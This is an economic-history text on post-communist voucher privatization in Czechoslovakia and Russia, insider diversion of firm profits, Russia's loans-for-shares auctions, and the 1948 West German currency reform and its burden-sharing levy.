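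Filer and Hanousek used the complete surviving records of the bids to measure the value of inside information. They checked whether the managers of the 25 largest funds bid more for shares that later traded at high prices, after accounting for everything the government had published about the firms. In the first round of the first wave, 23 of the 25 did, while individual citizens as a group did not. Most of the best-informed funds belonged to banks or to the national insurance company, whose clients included almost every firm in the scheme.

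This advantage shrank quickly. By the third round, heavy bidding had raised the prices of the good firms, so no more than five of the 25 managers still seemed to know something that the prices did not reflect. Individuals got shares worth about 75 percent as much per point as the funds did in the first round, and 98 percent as much by the fifth. Repeated bidding is an easy way to protect against insiders, but it came too late for many purchases because the funds had spent 38 percent of their points in the first round. It also did not protect citizens from tunnelling, in which those who control a firm strip out its assets.

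### The Russian voucher and the 51 percent option

Jezek (2020) notes in *The Czechoslovak Experience with Privatization* that Czechoslovakia started with a fairly stable currency and a small budget deficit. Russia started amid rapid inflation, and lobbies of managers and workers controlled its parliament. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) give the fullest account of the Russian programme in *Privatizing Russia*. All three advised the Russian government on privatization, so they are well informed but hardly neutral.

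Between October 1992 and January 1993, every Russian could collect one voucher from a savings bank for 25 roubles, about 5 US cents. People picked up almost 97 percent of them. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and its owner could sell it.

Local governments sold most small shops for cash. Larger firms in light industry, such as textiles and food, had to privatize. Firms in natural resources and defence needed the whole cabinet's consent, which they generally could not get in 1993. Each firm that privatized became a joint-stock company, and its workforce chose one of three options.

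| Option | What insiders could get | Price | Share of firms choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers: 25 percent of the shares, without votes. Top managers: 5 percent | Free for workers, nominal for managers | 21.0 percent |
| 2 | Workers and managers together: 51 percent, with votes | 1.7 times book value of July 1992 | 77.8 percent |
| 3 | Managers: up to 40 percent, if they promised to avoid bankruptcy | Very low | 1.3 percent |

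These percentages cover the 6,477 companies registered by July 1993. Under the first two options, insiders could get another 5 to 10 percent through an employee share plan.

Most workers said they chose the second option because outsiders might otherwise take control. The shares were also cheap, and because their price was fixed in July 1992 roubles, inflation made them cheaper in real terms every month. Workers could pay in cash, in vouchers or out of the firm's retained earnings. Taking 51 percent was not capture, because the law openly offered insiders that share.

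Citizens with vouchers competed for part of the remaining shares. The average firm that went to auction sold about 22 percent of its shares there, and government property funds typically kept about another 20 percent.

Russia's auctions were much simpler than Czechoslovakia's. Each firm held its own auction in a single round. Bidders could name a maximum price, but fewer than 2 percent did. The rest just handed in their vouchers, and officials divided the shares evenly among the vouchers. If a firm offered 1,000 shares, each voucher bought 25 shares if 40 vouchers came in, or a quarter of a share if 4,000 did.

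With this method, every small investor who bid got some shares, and everyone paid the same price. But Russian citizens couldn't learn from earlier rounds, as Czech individuals had done to catch up with the funds. Some managers also tried to keep other bidders away. The managers of the Hotel Minsk, in central Moscow, disguised its name for the auction, presumably so that they could buy more of the shares themselves.

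Even so, the auctions moved fast. They covered 18 firms in December 1992, 2,418 by the end of June 1993 and 5,925 by October. Those 5,925 firms employed about 32 percent of Russia's industrial workers.

### Why the designers accepted insider ownership

Boycko and colleagues saw the main purpose of privatization as taking firms away from politicians. They argue that state firms are inefficient because politicians want them to be. A minister who wants votes or fears unrest makes a factory keep workers it doesn't need, and pays for this with subsidies.

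Suppose that keeping unneeded workers costs a factory 100 million roubles a year in profit. While a ministry runs the factory, the minister can order it to keep them. If the manager gets the control rights, meaning the power to decide what the firm does, the minister has to persuade him, but a manager with no stake in the profits may agree in return for a small favour. If the manager also has cash-flow rights to a tenth of the profits, he personally loses 10 million roubles a year and will want at least that much in return. Politicians have to offer more at each step, so they will probably interfere less.

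On this view, taking control of a firm away from politicians mattered more than who got it. Boycko and colleagues would have liked strong outside shareholders to supervise the managers, but they still preferred having managers in control to having ministers in control.

They also argue that no programme could have passed without concessions. When they proposed theirs, the greatest threat seemed to come from groups in parliament that wanted workers to own everything. The reformers won these groups over with large worker shareholdings, and together they defeated the managers' lobby, which opposed privatization. Managers still got a valuable concession, because the law did not force a large outside owner on them. Local governments got the revenue from small shops and ran the auctions. The central bureaucracy got very little and fought the programme throughout.

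Once Russians had vouchers, the vouchers helped protect the programme. Boycko and colleagues recall that when a less reformist government took office in January 1993, it could not stop privatization without making the vouchers worthless. Poland planned to put shares in about 400 firms into ten foreign-managed funds and give every citizen a share in each fund. The Russian reformers rejected this model, partly because they feared that such large funds would lobby the state for subsidies.

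Privatization was popular in Russia, where a song called "Wow! Wow! Voucher!" spent months in the charts. In an April 1993 referendum, regions that had sold more industry gave President Boris Yeltsin more support, even after accounting for income and urbanization. But Boycko and colleagues admit that the sales may not have caused this support, since reform-minded regions may have been more likely both to sell industry and to back Yeltsin.

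Their political argument is harder to assess. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Stanley Fischer complained that they blamed politics for every decision they were uncomfortable with, when there was usually more than one way to satisfy the opposition. He added that Yeltsin could have pushed for more aggressive reform. Jeffrey Sachs, another early adviser, noted that Russia held no national elections between the failed coup of 1991 and December 1993, so the reformers were bargaining with an old elite that still held its positions. Czechoslovakia had removed many state managers in 1991, and its government could put firms into the auction without their managers' consent.

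This comparison supports the designers' claim that strong managers had to be bought off. It also suggests that Russia's managers were so strong partly because its leaders had postponed elections. Even if the concessions were unavoidable by 1992, they may have been avoidable a year earlier.

### What voucher prices said about Russian industry

Vouchers had a market price and could be exchanged for shares, so Boycko and colleagues could calculate the value of Russian industry implied by the auctions. By July 1993, the auctioned firms made up about 15 percent of industry, and investors had used vouchers to buy about 20 percent of their equity, or 3 percent of all industrial equity. They had paid about 15 million vouchers, each worth less than $10, for a total of at most $150 million. If 3 percent of Russian industry was worth $150 million, all of it was worth $5 billion. Other calculations gave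 up to $10 billion, about the value of one large American company.

The truck maker ZIL, which had over 100,000 workers and a lot of land in Moscow, was valued at $16 million. The Hotel Minsk, which had 154 workers, was valued at $8.4 million. American manufacturers were valued at about $100,000 per employee, and Russian ones at about $100.

Boycko and colleagues consider several explanations for this thousandfold gap.

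- **Bad factories.** Russian wages and living standards were about a tenth of Western levels, allowing for lower prices. If firms were worth less in the same proportion, this would explain a tenfold gap and leave another hundredfold to explain.
- **Lack of money.** Russians had little wealth, but perhaps $15 billion had left the country in 1992 alone, and foreigners could bid too.
- **Expropriation.** Shareholders expected others to take the profits. Workers would take them as wages, kindergartens and clinics, managers by selling assets to their own private companies, and the state through taxes, regulation or renationalization.

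They favour the last explanation, which implies that investors expected about 99 percent of a firm's value to go to other people. The economist Robert Shiller found it hard to believe that the average investor thought firms had almost no chance of making profits and paying them out. The price of a voucher doubled to more than $20 after Yeltsin defeated parliament in October 1993, which is some evidence that political fear mattered, but a doubling closes very little of a hundredfold gap.

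Sachs suggested checking whether investors would pay much more per share for a controlling block than for a small stake, as they should if expropriation explains the low prices. In that case, the $5 billion would measure what the shares were worth to outsiders with little power, and anyone who could gain control of a firm at these prices would have got an extraordinary bargain. The figure also excludes the most valuable natural-resource firms, which the programme had not privatized.

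### Points, vouchers and people who needed cash

In *Voucher privatization*, Boycko and colleagues defend tradable vouchers partly as a way to help the poor. They argue that someone who needs money now should be able to sell, and that a ban would only push sales into a black market where the poor would get worse prices. An open market with many buyers, they say, would give the poor a reasonably fair price. Opponents worried that the rich would buy vouchers from the poor for less than the underlying assets were worth.

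A poor Russian could sell a voucher almost at once, but for little money. Within two months, vouchers traded at 60 percent below their face value. Even at $10, a voucher was worth less than a week of a factory worker's wages. Someone who sold early in 1993 got less than half the dollar price that vouchers reached in November. The right to sell was most useful to people who could not wait, as with the Korean landlords who sold their bonds to pay for food. But holding on was also risky, because firms might never pay dividends. Boycko and colleagues give no figures on who sold or why.

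A poor Czech faced the opposite problem. She had to pay a week's wages for the book of points, and about a quarter of eligible Czechs did not buy one. If she joined the first wave, she had to wait at least 15 months for shares that she could legally sell. Points had no cash price, so she could not sell them in a panic at a discount. If she held out, she was likely to get far more than a Russian got for a voucher. Much of that difference came from what Czech firms were worth to outside shareholders, not from the ban on trading.

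The ban did not keep holdings dispersed, either. The 13 largest funds collected 56 percent of the points that citizens entrusted to funds, or about 40 percent of all points in the first wave. In Russia, investors could buy vouchers in bulk. When ZIL auctioned 30 percent of its shares, seven large investors with apparent business ties bought nearly all of them, amounting to 28 percent of the company. Boycko and colleagues welcomed such purchases because they wanted owners strong enough to stand up to managers. These large investors may well have got some of their vouchers from pensioners who sold them for a few dollars.

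## How insiders took control of the privatized firms

After voucher privatization, millions of Russians and Czechs were entitled to a share of firms' profits, but a few managers, bankers and fund operators controlled the firms. They decided whether any profit was left to share out, and they could often make more money by taking profits out of a firm than by owning part of it.

### When it pays to divert profit

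Suppose a manager owns a fraction *a* of a firm's shares and can move one crown of its profit to a private company of his own. Moving it wastes a fraction *c*, for instance on bribes, lawyers and bad deals that disguise the transfer. He gets 1 − *c* if he diverts the crown and *a* if the firm pays it out as a dividend, so he gains by diverting it whenever 1 − *c* > *a*.

Suppose a manager owns 10 percent of a factory that earns 100 million crowns a year, and loses 30 percent of whatever he diverts. If he diverts nothing, he gets 10 million. If he diverts everything, he gets 70 million, the other shareholders lose 90 million and 30 million is wasted. He would make more by being honest only if he owned more than 70 percent of the shares, or if the law made him lose more than 90 percent of what he diverted.

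Diversion usually gets harder as more profit is taken, because a firm that reports no profit attracts attention. Suppose the fraction lost on each crown diverted equals the share of profit already taken, rising from zero on the first crown to everything on the last. The manager with a 10 percent stake then stops after taking 90 percent of the profit. If better courts doubled the fraction lost at every point, he would stop at 45 percent.

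Equal shares make this problem worse. If the state gave the factory to 100,000 citizens in equal parts and gave the manager nothing, he would have no reason to leave any profit in the firm. Each citizen would have a right to 1,000 crowns a year. But if suing the manager cost a million crowns, someone paying for the case alone would need more than 1 percent of the firm to recover the cost from one year's profit. Nobody would own close to that much, so the shares could be almost worthless even though the factory made money. This makes it less surprising that Russian voucher prices implied that investors expected to lose about 99 percent of a firm's value to other people.

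The same arithmetic weakens one of the Russian reformers' arguments. Boycko and colleagues wanted managers to own shares so that politicians would have to pay more to make them keep unneeded workers. A manager who receives a tenth of the profits might well bargain harder with a minister, but that share does very little to stop him from stealing.

### How Russian managers gained control

Many managers had started taking control of their firms before the vouchers existed. Aslund (2010), in *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around*, recalls that a leasing programme from the last Soviet years let managers buy the state companies they ran. They were unsure they could keep these companies, so they gradually moved assets out. Aslund was one of the foreign advisers who wanted fast privatization to stop this.

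Workers then received large shareholdings, but these gave them little power. They depended on the manager for their jobs and often for housing, and their unions did not help much. Kryvoi's *Employee Ownership and Corporate Governance* describes Russian trade unions as traditional tools of management. Managers also bought workers' shares, sometimes through companies they owned. A worker whose wages were late, and who expected no dividends, had good reason to accept a low price. The manager could pay more than the shares were worth to the worker and still get a bargain, because the shares gave him control of the firm.

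Blasi, Kroumova and Kruse's *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997) reports surveys showing that in 1996 managers and workers together still held nearly three-fifths of the shares in the average privatized firm, while outsiders held about a third. On paper, ordinary workers owned roughly twice as much as top managers. These averages understate the managers' power, because workers rarely voted against them, and may also leave out shares that managers held through other companies.

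Even large, professional outside investors struggled to influence the privatized firms. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* (Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski) surveyed 148 Russian voucher funds, which made up 69 percent of the sector by size and held shares in about 5,000 firms. Insiders dominated those firms, so the funds had relatively little influence on operations.

Some managers refused to recognise outsiders as owners. In 1994 an aluminium smelter in Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, deleted a London trading group's stake from its shareholder register. The smelter kept the register itself, so the group had no independent record to rely on.

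Dilution was a less crude method. A firm issues new shares, usually to the people who control it, so the existing shareholders own a smaller part of it. Suppose a firm is worth $100 million and has a million shares, of which the manager owns 300,000. He has the firm sell his own company two million new shares at $10 each, a tenth of their value. The firm is now worth $120 million and has three million shares, worth $40 each. The other shareholders still have their 700,000 shares, but their value has fallen from $70 million to $28 million. The manager has gained the $42 million they lost, after subtracting the cost of the new shares.

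A rule against issuing shares below their market price, or one giving existing shareholders the first right to buy them, would prevent most of this dilution, but enforcement varied. In 1998 Russia's securities commission blocked a share issue by the oil company Sidanco that would have diluted its minority shareholders. A year later the oil company Yukos pushed through enormous issues of shares in its production subsidiaries to offshore companies. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, describe how courts kept minority shareholders from voting at the decisive meetings.

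Managers could also leave the shares alone and divert the revenue. An oil field that could sell a barrel for $15 might sell it for $6 to a trading company the manager owned, which would resell it for $15. The manager would gain $9 a barrel, and the oil field would look too unprofitable to pay dividends. The government would also collect less tax.

Kraakman and colleagues calculate that Yukos reported revenue of $8.60 a barrel in 1996, about $4 less than it should have, so nearly a third of the money had disappeared. They are critics of Yukos's owners, and their estimate depends on what they think the oil should have sold for. But they are not opposed to privatization itself, since they admit they were among those who recommended rapid mass privatization.

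### The Czech funds and tunnelling

Czech citizens seemed better placed because they had entrusted most of their first-wave points to investment funds. A fund with many shares in a firm could afford to supervise the firm's manager, but nobody had much reason to supervise the fund.

A fund could own up to 20 percent of a firm, and a separate management company ran the fund for a fee, often around 2 percent of its assets a year. If a firm's value rose by one crown, a fund with a 20 percent stake gained 0.2 crowns, and the management company's yearly fee rose by 0.004 crowns. So *a* was close to zero for the people who ran the fund, even though they could vote a fifth of the firm's shares, enough to dominate a meeting where most owners were absent.

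Viktor Kožený, a young Czech émigré who had studied at Harvard, set up the best-known funds in 1991. He called them the Harvard funds, although the university had nothing to do with them. In his advertisements, he promised people at least ten times the price of their voucher book after a year and a day, and this helped turn a sluggish scheme into a national craze. More than 800,000 people gave him their points, and his group became the third largest in the first wave.

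In 1996 Kožený merged his funds into an ordinary holding company, which was not subject to the rules for investment funds. Much of its property ended up with offshore companies. By then he was living in the Bahamas, where he denied any wrongdoing. A Prague court convicted him of fraud in his absence in 2010 and sentenced him to ten years in prison. Kožený had never run a state factory but became an insider during the reset by collecting other people's points, which shows that people other than the old managers could take advantage of privatization.

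Most of the big funds were managed by companies that banks owned, which created a different problem. The state still held large stakes in the banks, and the funds held shares in firms that had borrowed from the banks. A bank's fund manager might hesitate to close a failing factory if doing so would force the bank to admit that its loan was bad. The firm could then keep borrowing, which gave anyone who controlled it more money to take.

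Johnson, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer adopted the Czech term tunnelling in *Tunneling* (2000) to mean any transfer of resources out of a firm for the benefit of those who control it. They distinguish deals between the firm and its controller, such as cheap sales, loans and excessive salaries, from transactions, such as dilution, that increase the controller's share of the firm at the expense of other owners.

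Their main examples come from Western Europe, because they want to show that much tunnelling is legal. In one French case, the family that controlled a company called Peronnet set up a second company, which only family members owned. The second company built a warehouse and leased it to Peronnet. Minority shareholders complained that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to Peronnet, but the court sided with the family because Peronnet had a legitimate business use for the warehouse. The court didn't ask whether the minority shareholders had got a fair deal.

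Johnson and colleagues think judges in countries with detailed legal codes often check whether a transaction broke a specific rule and whether it had a plausible business purpose, but are reluctant to ask whether the controlling shareholder was loyal to the others. Even French courts could miss tunnelling, so new Czech courts with no experience of company law had little chance of catching it.

Share prices give a rough measure of the result. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, applied the test that Jeffrey Sachs had suggested to 39 countries, although Russia was not one of them. They took the price per share that buyers paid for a controlling block and subtracted the price of ordinary shares just afterwards. On average, control alone was worth 14 percent of the value of a firm's equity. In the Czech Republic it was worth 58 percent, the second-highest figure after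 Brazil's. The Czech figure is based on only a handful of sales and could easily be far off, but such a premium is hard to explain if controlling owners expected to share profits fairly.

### Loans for shares

Russia's most notorious privatization began after the vouchers had expired. In 1995 the government needed money, and the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that banks lend it some, with shares in large state companies as security. In theory, the bank that offered the biggest loan would get a company's shares. The government could take them back by repaying the loan by September 1996. If it didn't, the bank could sell the shares and keep 30 percent of any proceeds above the value of the loan, with the rest going to the state.

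This last rule protected the state only if the final sale was honest. Suppose a bank lent $100 million against shares worth $300 million. In an open sale, the gain would be $200 million, and the state would get $140 million. But the bank could organise the sale itself and sell the shares for $101 million to a company it controlled. The state would then get $0.7 million, and the bank's owners would have the shares. The government never seriously planned to repay the loans, so everyone involved could see that it was selling the companies.

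The auctions took place in late 1995 and covered twelve companies. Rules kept foreigners out of most of the auctions, including those for the most valuable companies. Banks helped run auctions that their own affiliates then won, and three of the most valuable companies went to bidders who had offered less than a rival.

| Company | Stake | Winning loan | Rival offer | What happened to the rival |
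|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | 38 percent | $170.1 million | $355 million | The organisers rejected it because the offer exceeded its guarantor's capital |
| Yukos | 45 percent | $159 million | $350 million | The organisers rejected it because part of the deposit was in government bonds rather than cash |
| Sibneft | 51 percent | $100.3 million | $175 million | It withdrew just before the auction |

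Potanin's bank won Norilsk Nickel with an offer $100,000 above the starting price. Bankers associated with Mikhail Khodorkovsky won Yukos, and Boris Berezovsky and Roman Abramovich won Sibneft. Russians called such men oligarchs.

The timetable meant that these men needed President Yeltsin to stay in office. He faced re-election in June and July 1996, and the banks could sell the shares only from September. His main opponent, Gennady Zyuganov, led the Communist Party, which wanted to reverse much of the privatization, so the banks could expect to lose the companies if he won. The banks gave Yeltsin money, and the television channels that two of the oligarchs controlled backed him heavily. Yeltsin won the second round by 54 percent to 40.

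The scheme was more than a straightforward purchase of political support. Rich bankers already had strong reasons to oppose a communist president, and several of those who paid for the campaign had won nothing in the auctions. Aslund says in The Moscow Times that one aim was to get rid of old managers who were too well connected, or too criminal, for a hostile takeover to remove. The opposition politician Grigory Yavlinsky, by contrast, calls the scheme "criminal capitalism" in an interview collected in University of Oregon's *Up for Debate*.

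### How much did the scheme matter?

Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees with the critics that the auctions looked corrupt, but argues that the stakes made up a small fraction of the market, that most of the prices were in line with international practice, and that the scheme explains little of the rise in Russian inequality. In his view, Soviet-era industrial managers gained more than the oligarchs. Some of these managers won loans-for-shares auctions. At the oil company Surgutneftegaz, for example, the pension fund won the stake, which left the company's long-serving director in charge.

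Official income statistics support Treisman on inequality. Russia's Gini coefficient rose from about 0.29 in 1992 to 0.41 in 1994, and it was slightly lower in 1996 than before the auctions, so loans for shares did not cause the general rise in inequality. However, surveys of household income barely capture a few very rich people and don't measure wealth, so they provide little evidence of how much the scheme added to inequality at the very top.

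His argument about prices is also partly right. When the auctions took place, nobody could have been sure what the companies would be worth in 1997, the year critics often use to judge what the winners paid. Khodorkovsky's group paid $159 million for 45 percent of Yukos, which values the whole company at about $350 million, and by August 1997 its market value was around $6 billion. But between those dates Yeltsin won the election and the Russian stock market rose about sevenfold. A year later the market was below its 1995 level.

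The rejected offers are a better guide, since other Russian banks made them at the same time and under the same political risks. The winners paid between 45 and 57 percent of what those banks offered for the three companies. The rival banks might have failed to pay, but this was never tested. Treisman's claim concerns most of the twelve cases, so it can be true even if these three, which created some of Russia's largest fortunes, were bargains.

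In *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) found that 22 business groups controlled by oligarchs accounted for about 40 percent of sales and employment in the industries they surveyed. Many of these groups had never taken part in loans for shares, which again fits Treisman's view that people overrate the scheme. Guriev and Rachinsky also found that oligarchs generally ran their firms more efficiently than other Russian private owners did. Treisman reports that the oligarchs' firms later did far better than comparable state companies or firms that the old managers had bought.

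The diversion condition accounts for both this and the stories of looting, though the two seem to conflict at first. An owner with 30 percent of a company gains by stripping its assets. Once he has squeezed out other shareholders and owns 80 percent, he would mostly be stealing from himself, so he does better by investing and letting the share price rise. Yukos followed roughly this course, fighting its minority shareholders until about 2000, then paying dividends and publishing much better accounts.

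The oligarchs may also have picked the most promising companies, which would make them look like better managers than they were. Higher oil prices after 1998 helped too, though they cannot explain an advantage over other oil companies. Even if the oligarchs turned out to be good owners, the citizens and workers whose shares they had diluted did not get their money back.

### Was it speed, weak law or the old managers?

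Kraakman and colleagues blame rapid privatization combined with weak law. In their account, mass privatization leads to massive self-dealing unless a country can already control self-dealing, which no country just leaving central planning could do. Russia then made things worse by selling its largest companies cheaply to people who were already good at skimming, and who used the profits to corrupt the government and block reform.

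In 1994 Boycko and colleagues treated the managers' thefts from state firms as a reason to privatize quickly, because every month of delay meant more theft. On this view, better laws would have been welcome, but there was no time to wait for them.

Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, put more weight on how Russia divided up its firms. They point to the shares given to insiders and to company boundaries that made no commercial sense, because Soviet planners had grouped plants together without considering whether the combined firm could make a profit. Under the diversion condition, a manager who expects his firm to fail within a year has little reason to protect its future profits, however many shares he owns.

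*Coase Versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compares the Czech Republic with Poland, which helps separate these explanations. Both countries had inexperienced courts in the early 1990s. But Poland set up an independent securities commission in 1991 with strong powers over share issues and the people who sold shares, whereas the Czechs left supervision to the finance ministry until 1998. Firms regularly raised money by selling new shares in Warsaw, but almost none did so in Prague, where the exchange removed more than a thousand rarely traded firms in 1997.

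The two exchanges started with different kinds of firms. Companies in Warsaw had mostly chosen to list and had published detailed information first, whereas vouchers put Czech companies on the market whether or not they were ready. Some of the difference would therefore have appeared even under identical rules. Still, the comparison suggests that a country can protect shareholders before it has good courts, if a regulator has the power and motive to act. Woodruff (2003), in *Property Rights in Context*, finds a similar contrast in how Poland and Russia came to treat company law, and traces it to privatization.

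Poland also privatized its large firms more slowly. Its mass programme began only in 1995, after years of political argument, and eventually covered 512 firms and fifteen state-created funds. Each firm had one lead fund with 33 percent of the shares. The other fourteen funds split 27 percent, workers got 15 percent and the state kept 25 percent. Adults could buy a certificate for 20 złoty, about $8, and later exchange it for one share in each fund. About 26 million people bought one.

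This design solved several of the problems that appeared in Prague and Moscow. Every firm had one shareholder large enough to supervise its manager, nobody could win more points through extravagant advertising, and each citizen held the same diversified portfolio. But it still depended on companies that managed other people's money for a fee. Certificates quickly rose to several times their original price, but the fund shares that replaced them lost much of their value over the next few years, and critics complained about the cost of the fund managers.

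Poland's privatization funds contributed little to its success. The programme was small, and most growth came from new private firms. Many large companies stayed state-owned without collapsing or losing everything to theft. By 1993, Boycko and colleagues had noticed that Polish state firms were restructuring without privatization. They credited competition, tight budgets and stricter supervision by banks. Polish workers' councils could also dismiss a director, so managers had less freedom to steal than Russian managers did.

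Delay was harmful in Russia because nobody supervised the managers of state firms. Elsewhere, supervision was possible and made delay fairly safe, which weakens the case for speed. But Russia could not necessarily have copied Poland by slowing down. Without Poland's budgets, councils and banks, a slower programme might have given the same managers more time to strip the firms.

### What happened to the firms and economies

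Cross-country studies disagree about whether mass privatization helped or hurt growth. *The Governance Grenade* (Hamm, Stuckler and King, 2010) finds that mass privatization programmes reduced growth, weakened the state and made property less secure. It suggests that privatization cut off the profits that had funded the state under communism, which left it unable to pay for the institutions that markets need. *Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (Bennett, Estrin and Urga, 2007) finds that mass privatization was the only method associated with faster growth. There were only about 25 post-communist countries, and they differed in wars, trade, oil and years under communism, so different statistical choices can easily lead to opposite answers.

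Studies of firms have much larger samples. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006), in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, followed thousands of manufacturers in four countries and compared each firm before and after privatization. Counting foreign and domestic buyers together, majority privatization raised productivity by about 15 percent in Romania, 8 percent in Hungary and 2 percent in Ukraine, but lowered it by 3 percent in Russia. Sales to foreigners raised it by 18 to 35 percent. Hungary mostly sold its firms for cash. Romania gave many away to insiders and citizens and still had the largest overall gain, so it is difficult to blame giveaways as such for Russia's result.

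In the Czech Republic, the type of owner seems to have mattered more than private ownership itself. *Ownership and the Temptation to Loot* (Cull, Matesova and Shirley, 2002) compared voucher firms with companies that had gone to a few large owners. The voucher firms did worse, in a pattern that looked like looting, especially where investment funds were in control. Politicians may have given the large owners better firms, so ownership might not explain the whole gap. But the pattern fits the incentives of the fund manager who could vote a fifth of a company's shares and had almost no claim on its profits.

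## The West German currency reform of 1948 and the levy that followed

On Friday 18 June 1948, the military governments of the three Western powers occupying Germany announced that a new currency, the Deutschmark, would replace the Reichsmark. The first laws took effect on Sunday, and from Monday all trade was in the new money. The public had a weekend to prepare, whereas Czech and Russian insiders had months to prepare for voucher privatization. By October, savers had lost more than nine-tenths of their balances.

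### How a new currency moves wealth

Replacing a currency does not have to make anyone richer or poorer. When France introduced its new franc in 1960, for example, it divided prices, wages, savings and debts all by 100. A currency replacement redistributes wealth when the government divides some of these amounts by more than others.

The 1948 reform in West Germany left the figures for prices and wages unchanged but cut savings and debts to a tenth or less. Savings accounts, bonds and life insurance policies lost most of their purchasing power because they are claims to a fixed sum of money, while houses and machines stayed as useful as before.

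Shares also escaped the write-down, and shares in indebted companies gained value. If a company has a factory worth 1 million marks and debts of 600,000, its shareholders have 400,000. If the debts fall to 60,000 and the factory keeps its price, they have 940,000. Someone with a tenth of the shares goes from 40,000 to 94,000, and the company's lenders bear the loss.

The occupiers did this because Germany had far too much money for the goods it could produce. The Nazi government had borrowed heavily to pay for the war while holding prices down by decree. Its debt reached about 400 billion Reichsmarks, roughly four times Germany's annual output in 1938. By 1948 shops were nearly empty and people bartered or used the black market. A Reichsmark in the bank was already worth much less than its face value, so the real losses were smaller than the face-value losses below.

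### The rules of June 1948

Tribe (2001) goes back to the text of the laws in *The 1948 Currency Reform* and says that many accounts get the terms of the conversion wrong. The third law sets the rates for savings and debts, and the German justice ministry still publishes it as *Drittes Gesetz zur Neuordnung des Geldwesens* (1948). A fourth law made the final cut to savings that October and was printed in Bavaria's law gazette, the Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt (1948).

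| What people had or owed | Reichsmarks to Deutschmarks |
|---|---|
| Cash, up to 60 marks a head | 1 to 1: 40 at once, 20 later |
| Wages, prices, rents and pensions | 1 to 1 |
| Most private debts, including mortgages | 10 to 1 |
| Life insurance | 10 to 1 |
| Bank savings | 100 to 6.5 in the end |
| Debts of the Reich, the old German state | Not converted |
| Land, buildings, machines and goods | Unaffected |

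Savers ended up with 6.50 Deutschmarks for every 100 Reichsmarks, a rate set in two steps. In June the law converted 100 Reichsmarks into 10 Deutschmarks, of which the saver could spend 5 and the other 5 went into a blocked account. In October the military governments cancelled 3.50 of the blocked marks, released 1, and set aside the remaining 0.50 for investment in securities.

The allowance of 60 Deutschmarks a head was less generous than it looked, especially for small savers, who got the worst rate of all. People handed over 60 Reichsmarks in cash for it, but anyone with a bank account also lost 540 Reichsmarks from the balance for each family member. A family of four with 2,160 Reichsmarks in the bank therefore lost the whole account and got the same 240 Deutschmarks as a family that had never saved.

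Tribe cites an estimate that 80 billion Reichsmarks in family accounts became 4.5 billion Deutschmarks of savings. Households spent all but 300 million of this in three months, apparently not yet realising that most of the blocked money was about to disappear.

### Two households

Two families of four each have a net worth of 10,000 Reichsmarks before the reform, not counting cash in hand. The first rents a flat and has 10,000 in the bank. The second owns a house worth 30,000 and owes 20,000 on the mortgage.

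The deduction for the allowance takes 2,160 Reichsmarks from the first family's savings. The remaining 7,840 convert at 6.5 percent to 509.60 Deutschmarks. With the allowance of 240, the family has about 750.

The second family's mortgage falls to 2,000 Deutschmarks. If the house still sells for 30,000, the family's net worth is 28,000, plus the same allowance.

A skilled worker in Hamburg earned about 10 marks a day both before and after the reform, so the first family's savings fell from 1,000 days' pay to 75. The second family's mortgage fell from 2,000 days' pay to 200. That family gained at the expense of whoever had lent it the money, directly or through a bank.

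The heaviest losses from the reform probably fell on people of moderate means who had saved for decades and owned no property, rather than on the poor. People with no savings had little to lose. In the American zone and sector in early 1946, 28 percent of adults had no bank account and another quarter had less than 2,000 Reichsmarks in theirs, according to a survey that Tribe quotes. The reform also shrank large balances, some of which belonged to people who had done well on the black market.

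People who held goods did very well. Traders had long expected a currency reform, even if they didn't know the date, so they had good reason to hold back stock until they could sell it for money worth having. This helps explain why shop windows filled up overnight. In 1949 West German lawmakers imposed a one-time charge of 4 percent on normal stocks held on the day after the reform and 15 percent on any excess. A merchant with 10,000 marks' worth of surplus cloth thus kept 8,500 after that charge, while a saver converting 10,000 marks at the final rate kept 650.

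### The half of the plan that the Americans dropped

The planners had expected this unfairness. In spring 1946 three advisers to the American military government, Gerhard Colm, Joseph Dodge and Raymond Goldsmith, drew up the plan that became the basis for the 1948 reform. Colm and Goldsmith were Jewish economists who had emigrated from Germany in 1933 and 1934 (Holtfrerich 2024). The plan combined a currency conversion at ten to one with a levy on people who had kept their property, to compensate those who had lost theirs.

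General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, accepted only the first part. In an interview held by the Truman Library, Goldsmith recalled Clay's answer: "We are not here to introduce social reforms into Germany." Clay did not object to a German government imposing a levy, but he thought it too close to socialism to impose himself. Hughes (1991) treats this suspicion of socialism as a main theme of American policy on the levy in *Lastenausgleich unter Sozialismusverdacht* (roughly, "burden-sharing under suspicion of socialism").

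The plan stalled in the council where the Americans, British, French and Soviets were meant to govern Germany together. When the Western powers finally acted alone, their conversion law kept a small part of the levy plan. It required German legislators to pass burden-sharing laws by the end of 1948, fund them with special taxes on property and keep the money in a separate fund. It also left the taxation of debtors' gains to German law.

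The Allied military governors imposed the losses on savers over a weekend, but the levy on those who had come out ahead needed parliament's approval, and legislators missed the deadline by more than three and a half years. In the meantime, an emergency law of August 1949 began collecting 3 percent a year of the wealth that owners had held in June 1948. This raised about 1.5 billion Deutschmarks in the year to March 1951.

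### The Equalization of Burdens Act

The full law, the Equalization of Burdens Act (*Lastenausgleichsgesetz*), followed in August 1952. It set a levy of 50 percent on the net assets that people and companies had held on 21 June 1948, payable in quarterly instalments until 1979.

Separate levies applied to gains from the currency conversion. They take up more than 100 sections of the bill in the Bundestag's *Schriftlicher Bericht des Ausschusses für den Lastenausgleich*, the report of the parliamentary committee in charge. The levy on mortgage gains charged owners the nine-tenths of their mortgage that had been cancelled in 1948, with reductions for war damage. The family with the house would owe up to 18,000 marks. If the property levy then took half of the remaining 10,000, the family would end up with 5,000 instead of 28,000. This calculation ignores exemptions and, more importantly, that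 the family had decades to pay.

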